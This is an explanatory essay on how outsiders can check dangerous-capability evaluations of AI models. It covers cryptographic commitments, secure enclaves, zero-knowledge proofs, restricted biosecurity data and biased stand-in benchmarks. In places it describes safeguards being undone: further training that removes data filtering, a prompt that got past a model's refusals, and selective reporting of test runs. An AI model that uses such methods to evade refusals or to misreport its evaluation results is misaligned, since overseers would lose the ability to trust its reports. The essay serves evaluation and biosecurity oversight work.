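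Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models with fines. It can demand documents, and it can evaluate a model itself if those aren't enough or if it is investigating a systemic risk. To do this, it may request access through an API or other technical means, including the source code. Article 92(2) lets it appoint independent experts to do the evaluation, which Bucknall and colleagues see as an early form of accreditation.

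The Commission could therefore have its own virologists put new questions to the virology developer's model, though perhaps only after the model is released. If they had to use the developer's API, the developer could still read the questions. Bucknall and colleagues also warn that a badly designed legal requirement could force developers to risk the security of their own weights.

Besides the technical remedies, one way to protect both sides is to let a neutral intermediary see the whole evaluation and tell each side only what that side needs to know. Bucknall and colleagues expect developers to resist giving up that much control.

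### Fixing the questions in advance

The simplest of these is a commitment based on a hash, the short fingerprint of a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a different file that matches it or to work back from the hash to the contents. The institute could use one as follows:

1. It puts the questions, answer key, grading rules and threshold into a file, along with a long random number.
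2. It publishes the file's hash, with the date, before the test.
3. After the test, it shows the file to a reviewer, who computes the hash again and compares.

If the hashes match, the institute didn't change the key after it saw the model's answers. Without the random number, someone who knew a four-option question could find the answer by hashing the question with each option and checking which hash matched.

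The developer could have committed to its own test in the same way. Unlike a written report, this would have proved to a reviewer that the developer chose 65% before it knew the score.

With a single hash for the whole file, the institute has to reveal everything or nothing. A Merkle tree avoids this. The institute hashes each question, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash is left to publish. It can later reveal one question along with at most eight other hashes, and a reader can confirm that the question was among the 200. An outsider could pick a number at random and receive that question as the published example. A redacted question wouldn't match its hash, so the institute would have to hash the hazardous words separately from the rest.

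Commitments take almost no effort to make, but they prove only that a file hasn't changed. A developer could commit to ten versions of a test and later reveal only the one with the most convenient result, unless a public register listed all ten. A commitment also doesn't show that the model hadn't already been trained on the questions.

### Running the test in an enclave

To run the test, somebody has to bring the questions and the model together on one computer. An enclave is a protected part of a computer that encrypts everything in its memory, so even the owner of the machine can't read it. The manufacturer builds a secret number into each chip, and the chip uses it to sign a report on the software it is running. (Engineers call this a remote attestation, but it comes from a machine, not from a person who has judged the material.)

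In the procedure that Trask and colleagues describe, the institute's test would work like this:

1. One side rents the enclave. Its only special power is to switch the enclave off.
2. Both sides request a signed report with a hash for each layer of software, and compare these with the hashes they expect. Each request includes a fresh random number, so nobody can pass off an old report as new.
3. The developer uploads its model and the institute uploads its questions, over encrypted connections.
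4. Each side reviews the other's code. Nothing runs until both approve.
5. The enclave runs the test, sends the results to the agreed recipients and shuts down, which destroys the memory keys.

Code review could expose trade secrets in the code itself. Trask and colleagues let each side black out parts of its code if software confirms that the hidden parts call only functions approved as harmless. Hidden code could add two arrays of numbers, for example, but not open a network connection.

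The two sides also have to decide what may leave the enclave. If only the number of correct answers leaves, it reveals almost nothing about the weights, since a whole number from 0 to 200 carries less than eight bits of information. But then nobody can regrade the answers or count the refusals. The institute can do both if it receives the full answers, but the developer then has to trust it with whatever a model without refusals may have written.

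#### A signed result that others can check

In *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025), an enclave signs a statement that links the score to hashes of the model, the test code and the questions, and publishes it in a public log. Anyone outside the two organisations can then confirm that the score belongs to those exact files without seeing them.

The test used Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, on ordinary processors. The table compares running the model inside the enclave, on the same type of processor outside an enclave, and on a GPU.

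| Setup | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second | Score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, compressed model | $5.80 | 1.84 | 51.4% |
| Ordinary processor, compressed model | $2.61 | 2.04 | 52.6% |
| GPU, uncompressed model | $0.12 | 202 | 58.9% |

Using the enclave costs about twice as much as using an ordinary processor and about 48 times as much as using the GPU. (The paper's introduction gives the second figure as 21.7, but that is the ratio between the ordinary processor and the GPU.) If each virology answer took 500 tokens, the whole test would take 15 hours and cost $5.80, which almost any institute could afford. With 10,000 tokens of reasoning per question, it would take nearly two weeks on one machine.

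The difference in scores is more troubling. Schnabl and colleagues had to compress the model to fit it into the enclave, and they attribute the lower score to the compression and a shorter context. The 7.5-point gap is larger than the seven points between the virology developer's score and its threshold. They suggest that an enclave could sign a statement that the compressed model came from the full one, so that the audit counts as an approximation. The signature would prove the compressed model's origin, but not that it performs as well as the full model.

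#### From GPT-2 to Gemini

GPUs with built-in enclaves avoid much of this problem. In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report a 2024 pilot by OpenMined, a nonprofit that writes privacy software, with staff from AISI and Anthropic. In place of secrets, the pilot used the small public model GPT-2 and five rows of a public biology dataset. Agreeing on the computation and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, of which the transfer and computing took 1 minute and 11 seconds. The participants spent the rest proposing and approving code, even though they were all on the same call.

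Tests with real secrets followed in 2026. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes the two tests, both of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, used unreleased prompts from the benchmark organisation MLCommons, and Singapore AISI used its own. Neither evaluator could see the weights, and Google DeepMind couldn't see the prompts or the answers. AVERI's staff decrypted the answers and graded them. The prompts covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, and the Singapore set focused on whether the model would produce harmful content. These prompts mostly test whether the model refuses, so the pilots don't yet show how a dangerous-capability evaluation would go.

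Both pilots cite NVIDIA's figure of less than 5% for the loss of speed, and neither reports its own measurement. If the figure holds, the virology test would run almost as fast in a GPU enclave as outside one. Model size is the obstacle. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small model from 2025, ran on a machine with a single 80-gigabyte GPU. At two bytes per weight, a model with a trillion parameters needs 2,000 gigabytes, or at least 25 such GPUs. The team leaves enclaves that span many machines to future work.

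The protection was also weaker than "cryptographic guarantees" suggests. An enclave is safe only if the cloud provider and the chip's manufacturer don't collude against the user. In this pilot Google owned the model, ran the cloud, and signed and verified the reports on the software. The team couldn't inspect all of Google's code for running the model, a limit AVERI knew about and accepted. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild the enclave's operating system exactly from its source, because each build uses private signing keys. This still protects an evaluator better than a promise not to keep logs, since a leak would require a flaw or deliberate deception in the system, not just a careless setting.

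Researchers have also broken some enclaves, for example by measuring signals that leak from the chip. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on hardware from several manufacturers, so that readers can choose which signature to trust. But each additional system could also leak the questions or weights.

The US government is also interested in the method. According to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026), CAISI and OpenMined agreed in March to study evaluations in which the data, models or benchmarks must stay confidential.

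### Proving a score without showing the weights

A zero-knowledge proof uses mathematics instead of trusted hardware to show that a developer carried out a computation correctly, without revealing the secret numbers in it. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) describes how this works for a test score. The developer commits to its weights, runs the model on the test, and produces a proof that the committed weights gave that score. The design can also compare the score with a threshold.

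The developer first writes the model's calculations as a long list of equations. The reader can't check billions of them one by one, but can check them all at once at random points. Many systems do this with a method called sumcheck. Suppose the developer claims that

h(x, y) = x + 2y + 3xy

adds up to 9 over the four cases in which x and y are each 0 or 1. (The four values are 0, 1, 2 and 6.) The check takes two rounds:

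1. The developer adds up the cases for y and sends the result, 5x + 2. The reader confirms that the values at x = 0 and x = 1, which are 2 and 7, add up to 9. The reader then picks a random x, say 4, where the formula gives 22.
2. The developer sends h(4, y), which is 14y + 4. The reader confirms that 4 and 18 add up to 22, and picks a random y, say 3, where the formula gives 46.

Finally, the reader checks that h(4, 3) is 46. In a real proof, h depends on the secret weights, so the developer supplies this value, and the commitment prevents the developer from giving a false one.

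If the developer had claimed a total of 10, it would have had to send a false formula in the first round. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so the false formula would almost certainly give the wrong value at a random x from an enormous range, and the error would carry through to the final check. Each round halves the number of cases, so about a million cases take 20 rounds. Real systems also mask the formulas with random numbers so they reveal nothing about the weights.

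#### What the proofs cost

Proofs take little computation to check but are slow to produce. In *zkComposer*, Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues (2026) timed an earlier system, zkGPT, on a machine with 192 processor cores. GPT-2 took 0.095 seconds to generate 64 tokens, and the proof took 147.7 seconds, more than 1,500 times as long. Their own method, which splits the proof into parts and works on them in parallel, was up to 6.84 times faster.

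Other teams have produced proofs for larger models. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports measurements of zkLLM, and *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) collects published figures for zkLLM and one other system. The last column of the table below estimates the time needed to prove 200 virology answers of 64 tokens each, one after another. The zkLLM estimate assumes that one proof can cover a question and its whole answer.

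| System | Model | Proving time | 200 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkGPT | GPT-2 | 147.7 seconds for 64 tokens | 8 hours |
| zkLLM | Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | 388.3 seconds per run | 22 hours |
| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | Under 15 minutes per run | Under 50 hours |
| zkPyTorch | Llama-3, 8 billion parameters | 150 seconds per token | 22 days |

These times are acceptable for a test that a developer runs once before a release, and several machines could share the work. Proving times have also fallen quickly. Chen, Tang and Kang (2025) warned in *ZKTorch* that a general-purpose proof system could need hundreds of hours for a single run of Llama-2-7B. But the models are still far smaller than the ones that threshold claims are about. If proving time grows in proportion to size, a model with a trillion parameters would need about 19 hours per question, or 160 days for the whole test.

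Narrower claims take less computation to prove. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) certifies the value of a training objective for committed weights on public sequences, in 41 to 59 seconds per proof, although its speed tests used artificial inputs. *Towards Verifiable AI* proposes checking only sampled paths through the network, which cuts the reader's checking time from 2.36 seconds to about 12 milliseconds. Checking sampled paths presumably gives less assurance than proving every step.

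Proof systems also run a model using whole-number arithmetic instead of its usual arithmetic, as Chen and colleagues explain, so the proof applies to a slightly rounded version of the model. This version may answer a few questions differently from the original.

#### Only one of the two secrets

In the survey's design, the weights are secret but the test questions are public. Even if the questions were hidden from the reader, the developer would still need them to run the model and produce the proof. Bucknall and colleagues make the same criticism of two earlier proposals for auditing with zero-knowledge proofs, which both assume the model's owner can see the whole audit. An institute that wants to hide its questions from the developer therefore needs an enclave or an intermediary.

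The method suits the original virology test better, because in that test the developer holds both the model and the questions. With a variant of the survey's design, the developer could commit to both and prove that the model got 116 answers right without revealing either. If another AI model graded the answers, the proof would also have to cover the grader's calculations. And if the model used web search, the proof couldn't show that the search tool had worked properly.

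### What a valid proof leaves open

Even if all of this works and the virology developer publishes a valid proof of its 58%, the answer key could contain mistakes and the prompt could be weak. The proof shows only that the developer used the key and prompt it committed to. The developer could also have run the test five times in five enclaves and published the lowest score, unless every run automatically went into a public log.

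A proof about one checkpoint also doesn't show which checkpoint customers use. Schnabl and colleagues partly solve this problem. In the last step of their design, the public model also runs in an enclave, which compares the model's hash with the one in the audit log and does not start if they differ. Each user then gets a signed statement that the answer came from the audited model. But the developer would have to run its whole service in enclaves, and no large developer appears to do so for this purpose. Without such a system, outsiders have to take the developer's word that it released the model it tested.

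A double-blind test also prevents the developer from checking the answer key. If the model scored 66% on the institute's test, the developer would have a strong motive to look for mistakes in the key, and its virologists might find some if they could see it. The institute should therefore have other virologists check the key before the test, and agree in advance on a neutral expert who can read the disputed questions if the developer challenges the result.

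## Why the tiers fail when the artifacts are hazardous

An enclave lets someone run a test without reading it. The bronze, silver and gold tiers aim instead to let any stranger repeat a study quickly, which is good as long as nobody can do harm by repeating it. But suppose the virology developer's 200 questions and answer key would help someone misuse a virus, and a version of the model without refusals would help even more.

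### A gold package works for attackers too

If the person rerunning the evaluation is an attacker, the order of the tiers should be reversed. With a bronze release of the virology test, the attacker would have to install the software and work out the settings. A gold release would supply a model that answers dangerous questions, already connected to its tools, and one command to start it, so the attacker would only have to enter new questions.

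The questions and key could also serve as training material. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes an attempt to make gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, as dangerous as possible through further training. The biology material included public test sets such as WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to weapons. An automatic grader would also help with such training, because reinforcement learning needs a score for every answer.

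The Paraphrase Project ran into this conflict when *Science* rejected its first submission as too vague to reproduce. Reviewers needed the same details as attackers, and Horvitz told The Tech that "design replication [by bad actors] is the exact same thing we're trying to avoid".

The best reply is to keep the gold package but let only approved people run it, inside a secure environment. A checker could log in, type one command and read the score. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) sets out the Biosecurity Data Levels in more detail and describes such an environment for training AI models on pathogen data. It has isolated machines, no incoming internet connection and tight control over what software users install.

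They call these environments expensive to run and want the US Congress to fund a shared platform, with usage fees to sustain it. Some of the security measures also suit long-term users better than visitors checking a result. For the two most hazardous data levels, they propose recognising people by how they type and move the cursor, but this takes months of recordings for each person, which a virologist visiting for a week to check one score won't have.

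Isolation can also change the result. The virology model could search the web during the test, which is impossible on a machine without an internet connection. A stored collection of pages would be a partial substitute. Vishwarupe and colleagues mention that Anthropic used a fixed index of about 100,000 human-verified web documents in one evaluation so that others could reproduce it. A fixed index keeps the search results the same from run to run, but real users can search the whole web, so the score may understate how much the model helps them.

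### Privacy methods don't remove the hazard

The 2021 standard recommends differential privacy for models trained on confidential records. A training procedure M has this property, with privacy level ε, if for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set of outcomes S,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S)

With ε = 0.1, one patient's record can raise the probability of any outcome by at most about 11%, so the model reveals very little about that patient. The guarantee weakens when many records have the same content. With 100 such records, the probability can rise by a factor of up to e^10, or about 22,000, so the guarantee provides practically no protection.

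A model can learn what many records have in common even when nobody can tell whether any particular record was in the training data. This is an advantage in medical research, where a model is useless unless it learns what many patients have in common. But if a dangerous technique appears in 100 papers, the model can learn it in the same way.

Deleting sensitive details fails for a similar reason. Researchers can remove a patient's name without changing a survival prediction, but the dangerous part of a virology question is often what makes it a good test.

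Synthetic questions are good enough for debugging a harness, but a synthetic test that measures the same ability as the original must require the same knowledge, and its answer key will contain that knowledge. In the gpt-oss study, researchers trained the model partly on a synthetic dataset for debugging biological protocols, the skill in which it was furthest behind human experts. The training substantially raised the model's scores on many biology tests. The synthetic data's contribution is unclear, but the researchers evidently expected invented examples to teach a real skill. Reviewers should therefore judge a synthetic set by its content, as they would the original.

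### When the model is the hazard

Under the 2021 standard, authors who can't share their data must still share their model. This fallback fails here because the model may be more dangerous than the questions. It can answer new questions as well as the 200 whose answers are in the data. Nobody can recall the model after its release either, because people may have copied the weights within minutes.

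The developer might instead publish a version that never learned the dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters after removing documents related to biological threats from the training text. The filtered models kept their general knowledge and resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on the missing subject, but they could still answer questions about it when the prompt included a passage with the answer. None of the defences in the study withstood further training combined with such passages.

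Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, tried the same approach with models trained on protein sequences instead of text. They left viral proteins out of the training data, then measured the cost of undoing the filtering. Undoing it in their largest model, which has three billion parameters, took 12 to 20 hours on one H100 GPU, or $47 to $79. They estimate that one of the long training runs in *Deep Ignorance* would cost about $50.

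Computing is therefore hardly an obstacle, but suitable data may be. WMDP and its accompanying material cost more than $200,000 to develop, and O'Brien and colleagues suspect that truly hazardous training data would be harder to assemble. They released their models and code but withheld the documents their filter removed, so outsiders can retest the models but can't check exactly what the filter took out.

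Publishing the filtered model and withholding the removed data is a reasonable compromise when the data are scarce, but it does little when they are easy to get, as with the viral proteins that the other study took from a public database. Testing a filtered model also couldn't confirm the virology developer's 58%, because a different checkpoint produced that score.

### What each additional holder costs

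If the artifacts stay restricted, somebody has to decide how many outsiders may hold them. Vishwarupe and colleagues name leaks as a risk of confidential review but give no rate. Suppose that each holder has a 1% chance of leaking the virology questions in any year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n holders leaks them within a year is

1 − 0.99^n

Suppose also that each holder has a 50% chance of finding a particular fault in the test.

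| Holders | Leak within one year | Leak within five years | Somebody finds the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 4.9% | 50% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 22.2% | 96.9% |
| 20 | 18.2% | 63.4% | Over 99.9% |

Going from one holder to five nearly doubles the chance of finding the fault. Going from five to 20 adds only about three percentage points to that chance, but 13 points to the yearly risk of a leak. The two rates behind these figures are invented, and real holders aren't independent, since several may use the same faulty software. But the benefit of adding another holder usually shrinks faster than the added risk, so a small group makes sense.

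The holder can admit more checkers without making more copies by letting them work in one enclave, but they may still remember what they read there. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest hidden identifiers that trace a leaked copy to its source, and decoy records that raise an alarm when someone uses them. These measures may deter leaks, but they can't retrieve questions that have leaked. Decoys can also distort a test's score, as ten fake questions among 200 would, unless the harness leaves them out.

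The owner can release withheld questions later but can't withdraw published ones, so starting with few holders is safer when the hazard is uncertain.

### Do harmless tests track hazardous ones?

A harmless stand-in would avoid leaks altogether, and anyone could run it. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced the best-known example, with 4,157 expert-written questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions cover the precursors, neighbours and components of dangerous knowledge, with sensitive material removed.

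In its *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), Meta tested the same four open-weight models on WMDP and two restricted tests, the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) and the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT). The HPCT covers practical work with pathogens that worry biosecurity experts. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | WMDP biology (public) | HPCT (restricted) | VCT (restricted) |
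|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.4 | 39.4 | 27.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 86.3 | 48.1 | 40.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 83.2 | 33.2 | 25.7 |
| Code World Model | 78.1 | 31.2 | 23.8 |

The rankings are nearly the same, but with only four models, chance alone would produce agreement at least this close one time in six. More importantly, a reader with only the public WMDP scores would miss a difference between the models in the top two rows. Llama 4 Maverick and gpt-oss-120b tie on WMDP, but gpt-oss-120b leads by 13 points on the VCT. Their VCT confidence intervals overlap slightly, but the gap is a little larger than chance would usually produce.

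WMDP may have become too easy to separate such models. Its questions could also have been in their training data, since the test has been public since 2024. The format explains part of the difference between the columns, because WMDP has one correct option per question and the restricted tests may have several. On a private Meta test with both formats, the same models scored 31 to 41 points lower when a question could have several correct answers, though the two versions used different questions.

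A high WMDP score doesn't always reflect knowledge either. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option gets 46% of the biology questions right, compared with 25% for random guessing. They removed every question that three other models had guessed correctly from the options alone, which left 868 of the 1,273. When they trained filtered models on deliberately false biology documents, the scores often rose. They suspect that the documents taught the models to exploit clues in the questions. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes a similar problem with some tests of biological models, which a model can pass using simple statistics such as sequence length.

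#### After filtering

A harmless test can become misleading after a developer filters the training data. Maiwald and colleagues measured how well their models predicted the effects of mutations, using a rank correlation where 1 means perfect agreement with experiments. The table shows how much the correlation rose from their smallest model to their largest.

| Training data | Improvement on viral proteins | Improvement on other proteins |
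|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 0.196 | 0.232 |
| Without viral proteins | 0.071 | 0.231 |

In the unfiltered models, performance on harmless and viral proteins improved together, so a test on harmless proteins would have been a fair guide to viral performance. In the filtered models, the same test would have greatly overestimated viral performance, which is at least an error on the side of caution. But when the team trained the filtered models on viral proteins, viral performance recovered while performance on other proteins got slightly worse. Anyone who tested only harmless proteins would have thought the model was losing ability.

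Test results for one group of viruses may not hold for another. In the largest filtered model, one virus family accounted for about 77.5% of the lost language-modelling performance, and mutation prediction for some other families hardly changed.

Other stand-ins make a model look safer than it is. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a sequence, and a high value suggests that the model has learned little about it. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) examined Evo 2, a DNA model whose developers had excluded many viruses from its training data. Before any further training, the researchers could predict how harmful a virus was from the model's internal values. Further training lowered perplexity sharply but improved these predictions only slightly, so perplexity had been a poor guide to what the model had learned from the filtered data.

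#### How good a stand-in has to be

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* proposes checking a stand-in on tasks that resemble it before relying on it for dangerous ones. It gives an out-of-sample R² above 0.25 as an example of a passing mark, meaning the stand-in explains more than a quarter of the variation in the scores it is used to predict. That mark is too low to support a threshold claim when the score is close to the threshold. If scores on the hazardous test have a standard deviation of 10 points between models, predictions from a stand-in that barely passes will typically be off by about 8.7 points, and the virology developer is only seven points below its threshold.

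Four models are also far too few to establish that WMDP tracks the VCT, because a correlation across so few models can be misleading. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) compared benchmarks of how safely AI agents behave. Two of them had a rank correlation of −0.64 across seven models, which suggested that models good at one were bad at the other, but the correlation across 18 models was +0.02.

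A substitute that more closely matches the hazardous material may itself be hazardous. Meta's own tests use "proxy agents", organisms that resemble dangerous ones but have less potential for harm. One of these tests has 400 questions based on 60 laboratory protocols. Meta keeps it private and lists it under "high risk capabilities", presumably because a protocol for a close relative would also help with the dangerous organism.

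Harmless tasks are still useful for checking that the harness and scoring work. *ABC-Bench* recommends that a program check the files an AI agent produces, which avoids disputes between graders. A public version with harmless tasks could then reach gold for everyone, while approved people run the hazardous tasks.

### Showing an ability and ruling one out

The tiers require the same artifacts for a claim that a model can do something as for a claim that it can't. To show that a model can help with a failed virology experiment, the developer could invite an independent virologist to choose a case, give it to the model and see whether it finds the mistake. The virologist could judge the answer without an answer key, a human baseline or the model's weights. One success would show that the model is capable of this, though not how often it succeeds.

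A claim that a model lacks a hazardous capability covers every prompt, tool and training method that somebody might try. If the model fails to solve a particular hazardous problem in 200 attempts, we can say with 95% confidence that its success rate is below about 1.5%. At a rate of 1.5%, a person who made 100 attempts would still have a 78% chance of succeeding at least once. Even that limit applies only to the prompt and tools tested. O'Brien and colleagues accept that attacks like theirs give only a lower bound on a model's worst behaviour, because someone else may find a stronger attack.

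When a developer claims that a model lacks a capability, a gold-tier rerun would only repeat the developer's prompt. To challenge the claim, checkers must be able to change the prompt, add tools and train the model further. Checking such a claim therefore requires more access than checking a demonstration that the model has the capability, but the developer usually has little reason to grant that access.

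Several researchers have argued that a model probably lacks an ability if many different attacks, including further training, fail to bring it out. Such failures are about the best evidence available that the ability is absent, but they are expensive to gather and never conclusive.

Developers can also make the narrower claim that a model adds little risk beyond that of comparable open models. This was Meta's main conclusion about Code World Model, which performs at or below the level of three such models. Outsiders can check this more easily than a claim that a dangerous capability is absent, since they can run all four models on the public tests. Meta tried several prompts but left out malicious training, because it assumed that the likely attacker isn't an expert in developing language models. It then released the model with open weights, so experts can do that training themselves. Meta's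 conclusion would fail if further training helped Code World Model much more than the others.

### Results that are hazardous in themselves

The easiest claims to demonstrate can be the most dangerous to publish. In October 2023, Horvitz's team brought an early paper to an AI safety workshop, reporting that nearly all the AI-redesigned toxin sequences had passed screening at four DNA companies. According to The Tech, Greg McKelvey, then biosecurity lead at the US National Security Council, held up the paper and told the team, "You probably don't want to distribute this." Even without the sequences, attackers would have learned from the result that the method was worth trying.

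The virology test has a milder version of this problem. An overall score of 58% is little use to an attacker, but a log of scores by topic shows where the model is most reliable, which could guide misuse if the public can use the model. The developer could merge small topics or give the detailed scores only to approved people, but public readers could then not see whether the wrong answers cluster in one subject. Publishing the prompt that got past the refusals would be riskier still, and the developer should fix that weakness before describing it.

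### Who decides when the hazard changes

Material can become safer after a fix. The updated screening software caught almost all of the potentially hazardous sequences, so the redesign study was less useful to attackers by the time *Science* published it. Publication is still somewhat risky if some companies haven't installed the update.

Other material becomes more dangerous as tools improve. In their data levels, Bloomfield and colleagues rank laboratory measurements of what a virus does above plain genetic sequences because they assume the measurements are especially useful for training dangerous models. But some models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that the levels will need revision if this works well enough. Many sequences are already public, though, and moving them to a higher level wouldn't remove the copies people already have.

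Under the proposal, an independent Pathogen Data Board, with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics, would write the rules and revise them regularly. Researchers would classify their own data before collecting them, and a committee would review the classification. Restrictions would end for data on a pathogen that is causing a major outbreak.

Nobody has the job of declassifying AI evaluations. The virology developer shouldn't do it, because it has commercial reasons to keep an embarrassing test secret. An independent holder is a better choice, but it would get the blame for a harmful release and little credit for a useful one, so it may never declassify anything. A fixed annual review would help. The holder could publish a short reason for keeping each group of questions restricted, and questions without a good reason would become public. The holder should also review the questions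 when a much stronger model comes out, because material that only a specialist can use today may be useful to a beginner with that model's help.

### Which tiers survive

The table applies the two-axis scale to a test whose questions and model are both hazardous.

| Tier | Public | Approved people | Nobody outside (developer only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bronze | Fails, except for harmless stand-ins | Survives with few copies | Survives, but outsiders can't check anything |
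| Silver | Fails, although harmless software and records can be public | Survives with few copies | Survives, but outsiders can't check anything |
| Gold | Fails, and helps attackers most | Survives inside a secure environment | Survives, but a thief would get a working system |

For such a test, only the middle column gives outsiders a way to check the original result. Even there, no tier requires the developer to let checkers change the prompt or train the model further, which they need to do to test a claim of absence.
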